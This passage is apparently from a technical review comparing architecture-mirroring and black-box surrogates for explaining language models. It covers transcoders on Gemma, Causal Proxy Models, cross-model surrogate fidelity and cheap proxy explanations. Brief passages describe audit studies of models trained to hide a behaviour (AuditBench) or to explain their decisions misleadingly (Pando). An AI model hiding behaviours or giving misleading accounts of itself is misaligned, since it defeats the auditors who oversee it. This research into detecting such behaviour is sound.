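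Lange and colleagues then tested the verb features on other text. The features were active in the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts that contained lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 prompts without such lists. When they set the features to moderately negative values, Gemma predicted "selling" instead of "sell". In a licence they had made up, the same change made Gemma switch to words like "publishing" and "printing". They argue that a feature with such general effects is a real step in the computation, and that the CLT left it out.

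These tests show that the features can control the form of a verb, even in a text Gemma has never seen. They don't show that Gemma needs the features to reproduce the real licence, because it could have both a general mechanism for verb lists and a memorised shortcut that is sufficient on its own. Setting the features to negative values can push the answer away from "sell" whether or not the model needs them, just as negative values could change "Austin" in the Dallas experiment. The absence of the verb features from the CLT's explanation doesn't settle the question either, since the CLT may have missed them or they may contribute little here.

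Lange and colleagues could reject the CLT's account of the Boolean network because they had set the network's weights themselves. Nobody knows Gemma's true mechanism for the licence, so there is nothing to check either graph against. Lange and colleagues accept that Gemma may use a lookup, in which case the CLT would be right and the intermediate step in the per-layer transcoders' graph would not exist in Gemma. Both surrogates copy the order of Gemma's layers, so this similarity to Gemma is not a reason to prefer either one.

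A more informative experiment would set the verb features to zero in Gemma itself and check whether it still recites the licence. If "sell" became much less likely, that would be evidence against the lookup account. If nothing changed, the account would be more plausible, but Gemma might still be using verb features in other layers or ones the transcoders missed.

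## Direct comparisons between structural and black-box approaches

Researchers have rarely fitted an architecture-mirroring surrogate and a black-box surrogate to the same language model and compared them at equal prediction fidelity. Most evidence is less direct. Some studies compare tools that use a model's internals with tools that only query it, and others test whether one language model can stand in for another.

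### With and without the target's internals

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write surrogates for models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. For the two targets that were small neural networks, Astra could only send inputs and read predictions in one condition, and could also load the weights in the other. The surrogates reproduced the networks' outputs almost equally well in both conditions, with an average R² of 0.947 from queries alone and 0.951 with the weights.

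Access to the weights therefore hardly improved the fit, although only six runs used them. The surrogates had the same form in both conditions, a sum of terms for the patient's characteristics and for pairs of characteristics. None of these terms corresponded to a neuron, so the experiment compared levels of access, not kinds of surrogate. The surrogates were also long, with a median of 128 terms and an average R² of 0.976 across all 32 models in the study. A surrogate that an analyst fitted with 42 terms reached an R² of 0.959.

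Two studies of language models also found that access to internals often adds little. In *AuditBench* (2026), an automated auditor tries to discover a behaviour that researchers have trained a target model to hide. The auditor succeeded most often with black-box tools that use a helper model to write varied prompts. It did worse with five tools that read the target's activations, though in one group of targets these tools raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%.

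*Pando* (2026) describes a more controlled test. Researchers fine-tuned a language model to follow a known decision tree and varied whether it explained its decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. They gave the black-box and white-box methods the same questions and answers. When the model explained itself truthfully, prompting it worked at least as well as every white-box method. When it didn't, access to the model's internals helped only if the method picked out the features that mattered to the decision.

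These tests measure how useful a tool is for finding or predicting behaviour, and black-box surrogates should be good at that. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures how much better an AI agent predicts a model's answers in counterfactual experiments with a tool than without one. Researchers could use the same design to compare a replacement model with a LIME-style surrogate of the same target model. To test mechanistic faithfulness, they would also have to ask the agent to predict the effect of changing an internal state.

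### Copies that learn from edited reviews

An older study came closer to testing both kinds of surrogate on one target. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) tried to predict how a sentiment classifier's output would change if a restaurant review expressed a different opinion about one thing, such as the service. They started their Causal Proxy Model (CPM) as a copy of the target, including its weights, then trained it to match the target's outputs on both original and edited reviews.

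The reviews came from CEBaB, a benchmark for which annotators edited 2,299 reviews to change what they said about the food, service, noise or ambiance. For example, an annotator might turn a complaint about the service into praise and leave the rest unchanged. The benchmark contains 15,089 texts, including the edited versions. During training, the CPM receives the original review and an indication of what changed, but not that review's edited version. It has to output what the target outputs for the edited version.

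Wu and colleagues indicated the concept change to the CPM in two ways. In the input version, they added a special token to the review that means, for example, "service becomes positive". In the hidden-state version, they used an interchange intervention. They reserved part of the CPM's internal state for each concept (192 numbers in layer 10 for BERT). To change the service to positive, they replaced the numbers for service with those the CPM had computed for another review that praised the service. Training then pushed the CPM to store its information about service there.

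The real effect of an edit is the target's output scores for the edited review minus its scores for the original. An explanation method's error is the distance between the effect it predicts and the real effect, averaged over many edits. If an edit changes the scores for "negative" and "positive" from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.2 and 0.8, the real effect is (−0.5, +0.5). A method that predicts (−0.4, +0.4) has an error of 0.14 for this edit, while one that predicts no change has an error of 0.71.

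The table gives errors for the hidden-state version trained on human edits. The second column combines the best results of earlier methods. The fourth column gives results for the copy trained without the interchange interventions, and the last gives results for the copy with no further training. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads text one word at a time.

| Target | Best earlier method | Hidden-state CPM | Trained without interventions | Untrained copy |
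|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| RoBERTa | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Wu and colleagues also tested two methods that don't copy the target's architecture. The S-Learner is a black-box surrogate that estimates the review's opinion on each of the four concepts and predicts the target's output from these estimates with a simple regression. Its error for BERT was 0.74, and adding the edited reviews to its training data reduced this only to 0.73. The other method used GPT-3 to write the edited review and then ran the target on it, which requires no surrogate or access to the target's internals. Its errors were 0.48 for RoBERTa, 0.43 for GPT-2 and 0.49 for the LSTM. It was nearly as accurate as the hidden-state CPM for the two transformers and more accurate for the LSTM.

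### Architecture or training?

The improvement came mainly from the counterfactual training. An untrained copy with the same architecture and weights as the target had errors about as large as those of earlier methods, or larger. The input version also did slightly better than the hidden-state version when both learned from human edits, so tying concepts to particular hidden states wasn't necessary for accurate predictions. The quality of the training pairs mattered a good deal. For BERT, the input version's error was 0.45 with human edits but 0.63 with pairs that matched each review to a different real review with the desired opinions.

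This doesn't show that architecture is irrelevant. Both CPMs started from the target's weights, and Wu and colleagues didn't train a different architecture on the same counterfactual task. The S-Learner was trained on the same edits, but it reduces each review to four opinions, so it might have performed badly with any training signal.

The untrained copy is identical to the target, so its high error also means that swapping those 192 numbers in the original BERT doesn't change the output the way a change in the service would. Training created that correspondence in the copy. A diagram of the hidden-state CPM would show a separate place for each concept, which would be correct for the CPM but wrong for BERT, even though the two have the same layers and give similar outputs.

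Wu and colleagues suggest using the CPM in place of the target. The CPM classified reviews about as well as the target did, and it predicted how edits would change its own outputs more accurately than how they would change the target's. If it replaced the target, the CPM would no longer need to be faithful to it, but this wouldn't help someone who has to explain a model already in use.

CEBaB has since become a reference point for such explanation methods. *LIBERTy* (2026), which presents a newer benchmark for concept-based explanations, notes that many popular methods tested on CEBaB often did no better than a simple baseline that looks for a similar text with the desired concepts.

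### One language model in place of another

A researcher who can't inspect a commercial model's internals may study an open model instead and hope that the findings carry over. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how justified this hope is for eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They used each model as a surrogate for every other.

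Their main test used BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. For each of 3,270 prompts, they recorded the model's log-odds:

ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false)

A positive ℓ means the model favours "true", and a larger one means it is more confident. They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in ℓ as that sentence's attribution. If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.8 and "false" 0.2, ℓ is log 4, or about 1.39. If deleting a sentence makes the two equally likely, ℓ falls to 0 and the sentence's attribution is 1.39.

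To compare two models, they calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit to the other's can account for. Prediction fidelity is the r² between their log-odds, and attribution fidelity is the r² between their attributions. For the five open models that they ran themselves, they also compared internal signals. One was attention, averaged over all heads and layers, from the end of the prompt to each sentence. The others describe how deleting a sentence moves the vector z from which the model calculates its answer:

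Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ · ‖v‖ · cos(Δz, v)

Here Δz is the change in the vector, and v is the direction that separates "true" from "false". A deletion can move the vector a long way without changing the answer if the movement is at right angles to v.

| What the two models agree on | Median r², all pairs | Median r², open pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (prediction fidelity) | 0.718 | 0.650 |
| Effects of deletions (attribution fidelity) | 0.451 | 0.399 |
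| Attention to each sentence | not measurable | 0.904 |
| Size of the internal change | not measurable | 0.843 |
| Alignment of the change with v | not measurable | 0.201 |

The models attended to much the same sentences, and deleting a sentence moved their internal states by similar amounts. The models were much less alike in whether that movement favoured "true" or "false". Attention in one open model also had almost no power to predict attributions in another, with a median r² of 0.005.

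Attention requires access to a model's internals and looks very similar across models, but it reveals little about which sentences affect the answer. Deleting sentences requires only an API that returns probabilities, and it measures those effects directly. Chlenski and colleagues call this contrast an access-validity inversion. It arises partly because the study judges every signal by how well it predicts the results of deletions.

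The figure of 0.005 also understates how informative attention is. Attention is never negative, while attributions are positive or negative depending on which answer a sentence supports. If half of the important sentences supported "true" and half "false", attention could track importance perfectly and still have no correlation with attributions. Chlenski and colleagues avoided this problem when they compared the size of the internal change with the size of another model's attributions. The median r² was 0.108 over the whole prompt, but 0.425 when they counted only sentences from the passage, excluding the instructions and question. So some internal signals do carry over between models, at least for judging how much a sentence matters.

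### Holding the correct answer fixed

Prediction fidelity can be high simply because both models usually get the answer right, so 0.718 and 0.451 are not enough to conclude that models give the same answers for different reasons. Suppose that on four true statements, one model has log-odds of 4, 4, 6 and 6 and another has 4, 6, 4 and 6. Within this group, their log-odds are uncorrelated. If the same happens with negative values on four false statements, the r² over all eight is about 0.92, because both models separate the true statements from the false ones.

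Attributions don't get this boost. Each one is the difference between two log-odds for nearly the same prompt, so whatever the correct answer adds to both cancels out. When Chlenski and colleagues held the correct answer fixed, most of the gap disappeared:

| Prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
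| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

On questions that both models answered correctly, they agreed more on the effects of sentences than on confidence. Chlenski and colleagues treat these last two rows as a diagnostic because they cover only part of the data and exclude all cases where the models disagree. Attribution fidelity of 0.4 to 0.6 is still moderate, compared with 0.175 for shuffled attributions and at least 0.913 for repeated measurements of the same models.

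The average also hides large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to identify the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o's answer. On the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for simple cues such as word overlap with the question. On the other prompts, it was right only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not predict when it would be a good surrogate.

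### Cheap models that explain expensive ones

LIME runs many altered copies of a text through the model it is explaining, which is expensive with a large commercial model. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimate that explaining 50 examples with 1,000 copies each would cost over $100 with GPT-4o. They therefore run the copies through a cheaper "proxy" model, such as one of the smaller Qwen 2.5 models, and use the resulting explanation for the expensive model.

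They first check whether the proxy is good enough for the task as a whole. On a sample of inputs, they compare explanations made with the proxy to explanations made with the target itself. For each input they calculate

d = q_proxy − 0.9 · q_target

where q is the share of altered copies on which an explanation predicts the target's output correctly. The proxy passes if a statistical test shows, at the 95% confidence level, that the average of d is above zero. It fails if there is no clear result after 50 inputs. For example, on a sentiment task, explanations made with Qwen 2.5-7B predicted GPT-4o's outputs with 89.6% accuracy, and GPT-4o's own explanations with 91.7%. The average of d is then 0.896 − 0.825 = 0.071.

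A proxy that passes still has to agree with the target on each input it explains. If their answers differ, the program queries the expensive target model instead. This screening matters most for small proxies and hard questions. On high-school chemistry questions, explanations from the smallest Qwen model predicted GPT-4o's answers with only 49.5% accuracy, but this rose to 69.4% on questions where the two models agreed. For explanations from Qwen 2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 73.4%. GPT-4o's own explanations reached 80.4% over all questions.

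The first check had an average precision of 98.9%, meaning that nearly all proxies that passed it were good enough. The paper's headline fidelity of over 90% is relative to the accuracy of the target's own explanations, so it doesn't mean that the proxy's explanations predict 90% of the target's outputs. On long film reviews, for instance, Qwen 2.5-7B's explanations predicted GPT-4o's labels with 70.9% accuracy, about 90% of the 78.4% that GPT-4o's own explanations achieved.

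The average cost of explaining GPT-4o fell to 9.5% of the original with proxies run on the user's own hardware, which the paper counts as free, and to about 13% with proxies at API prices. Savings were smaller on multiple-choice questions, where the models disagreed more often and the program had to query GPT-4o more often.

Liu and colleagues then used the explanations to improve prompts. Prompts often include worked examples, and removing unimportant ones saves money. They removed examples, starting with those an explanation ranked lowest, for as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its original performance. The table shows the percentage they could remove. The attention-based method ran on the same proxy but used the proxy's attention instead of the effects of deletions. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much of the improvement over random deletion the proxy achieved.

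| Task | Random | Proxy's attention | Proxy's explanation | GPT-4o's explanation | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 29.0 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 49.2 | 59% |
| Computer science | 35.6 | 39.1 | 43.0 | 50.2 | 51% |
| Microeconomics | 59.8 | 63.2 | 67.6 | 72.8 | 60% |
| Psychology | 61.0 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 72.8 | 75% |
| World history | 43.4 | 47.1 | 52.0 | 57.0 | 63% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 58.8 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 75.5 | 68% |
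| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 25.3 | 30.2 | 35.5 | 37.2 | 86% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 54.3 | 60.2 | 64.5 | 69.2 | 68% |

The proxy's deletion-based explanations outperformed its attention-based ones on all eight tasks, which fits the finding that attention is a poor guide to what affects an answer. The proxy's explanations achieved 91.3% of the compression possible with GPT-4o's own explanations. But random deletion already achieves much of that compression, and the proxy's explanations achieved on average only about two-thirds of the improvement over random deletion that GPT-4o's did.

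The proxies did better at finding poisoned examples, which are added to a prompt to make the model perform worse. Liu and colleagues added them until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%, then removed every example that the explanation marked as harmful. On a sentiment task, accuracy recovered to 94.0% with the proxy's explanations and 94.2% with GPT-4o's, compared with 87.1% after removing examples at random. On a physical common sense task, the figures were 90.7%, 91.5% and 79.6%.

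### Two meanings of fidelity

Liu and colleagues' fidelity of over 90% and Chlenski and colleagues' median attribution fidelity of 0.451 are not directly comparable because they measure different things. Liu and colleagues measure prediction fidelity, which is whether an explanation predicts the target's output on a particular set of altered texts. Chlenski and colleagues measure whether two models' outputs change by corresponding amounts when a sentence is removed.

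An explanation can score perfectly on the first measure and still misidentify the sentence that matters most. Suppose the target model's log-odds for "true" are 5. Deleting sentence A lowers them by 1, deleting sentence B lowers them by 3, and deleting both lowers them by 4. In a surrogate that takes less compute to run, the effects are swapped, so deleting A lowers the log-odds by 3 and deleting B lowers them by 1. Both models answer "true" whichever sentences are deleted, so an explanation made with the surrogate predicts all of the target model's answers. But it ranks A above B, even though the target model depends more on B.

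The studies also select different cases. Liu and colleagues use a proxy only after it has passed a test for the task, and only on inputs where it agrees with the target. They also compare its score with that of the target's own explanation, which is itself imperfect. Chlenski and colleagues' main figures cover every pair of models and every usable prompt, including pairs no one would choose. When they restricted the comparison to questions that both models answered correctly, attribution fidelity rose, so such screening seems to help by their measure too.

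Both results can therefore be right. A screened proxy is often good enough for predicting outputs or cleaning up a prompt, but it is less reliable for measuring exactly how much each sentence mattered to GPT-4o. The compression results are consistent with this, because compression depends on how the examples are ranked, and the proxy fell further behind on that task.

### Why another transformer is a weaker surrogate than a copy

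Neither study tests an architecture-mirroring surrogate in the strict sense. Qwen and Llama are both transformers, but layer 10 of one doesn't correspond to layer 10 of the other, and no head in one has a designated counterpart in the other. The parts of a replacement model do correspond to parts of its target, so researchers can change a feature in the surrogate and make the corresponding change in the target, as they did with Haiku's "Texas" features.

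The low agreement between models is thus evidence against assuming that two models must work alike because they have the same general design and give the same answers. It does not show that replacement models are unfaithful. Even models from the same family did not always agree more than models from different families. Llama 3.3-70B had a prediction fidelity of 0.852 with GPT-4o, higher than the 0.795 between the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen 2.5. Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B had the highest prediction fidelity of any pair, at 0.956, and the highest attribution fidelity, at 0.826.

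Chlenski and colleagues didn't compare transcoder features or swap internal states between models, and they studied only questions with a fixed set of answers. Two models could also use similar steps but give the evidence different weights, which would lower attribution fidelity even though their mechanisms didn't differ.

### Access and cost

A black-box surrogate needs only the target's outputs, but some methods need more than text. Chlenski and colleagues' measures require probabilities for the possible answers, so the researchers had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't provide them to users. If a model returns only text, researchers have to score how much the text changes, as MExGen does. An architecture-mirroring surrogate needs the target's weights and its internal states on a large amount of text, so normally only the developer can build one for a closed model.

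The two approaches also require computation at different times. Black-box methods need no training in advance, but every explanation requires new queries. Deleting sentences one at a time takes one run for each sentence plus one for the original prompt. Chlenski and colleagues could do this for four open models on a whole benchmark in two to four hours on a single A100 chip. Deleting single words takes about 100 times as many runs, so they tested only 10,000 of the 476,154 possible deletions on BoolQ.

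Transcoders need most of their computation up front for training, which Ameisen and colleagues estimated at 210 hours for Gemma 2. Researchers can then reuse the transcoder for any prompt, and the main resource they need after that is human labour. Šekrst and Geld contrast the effort that goes into a single graph with the billions of times people use a production model each day.

Without access to a closed model's internals, someone outside the company can build a replacement model only for a different, open model, and must then assume that the closed one works the same way. Chlenski and colleagues recommend measuring how well a surrogate matches its target at the level of the claim, using no more access than the claim requires. An auditor can use an API that returns probabilities to do this for a claim about which sentences matter, but checking a claim about internal steps would require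 the internal access that outsiders lack.
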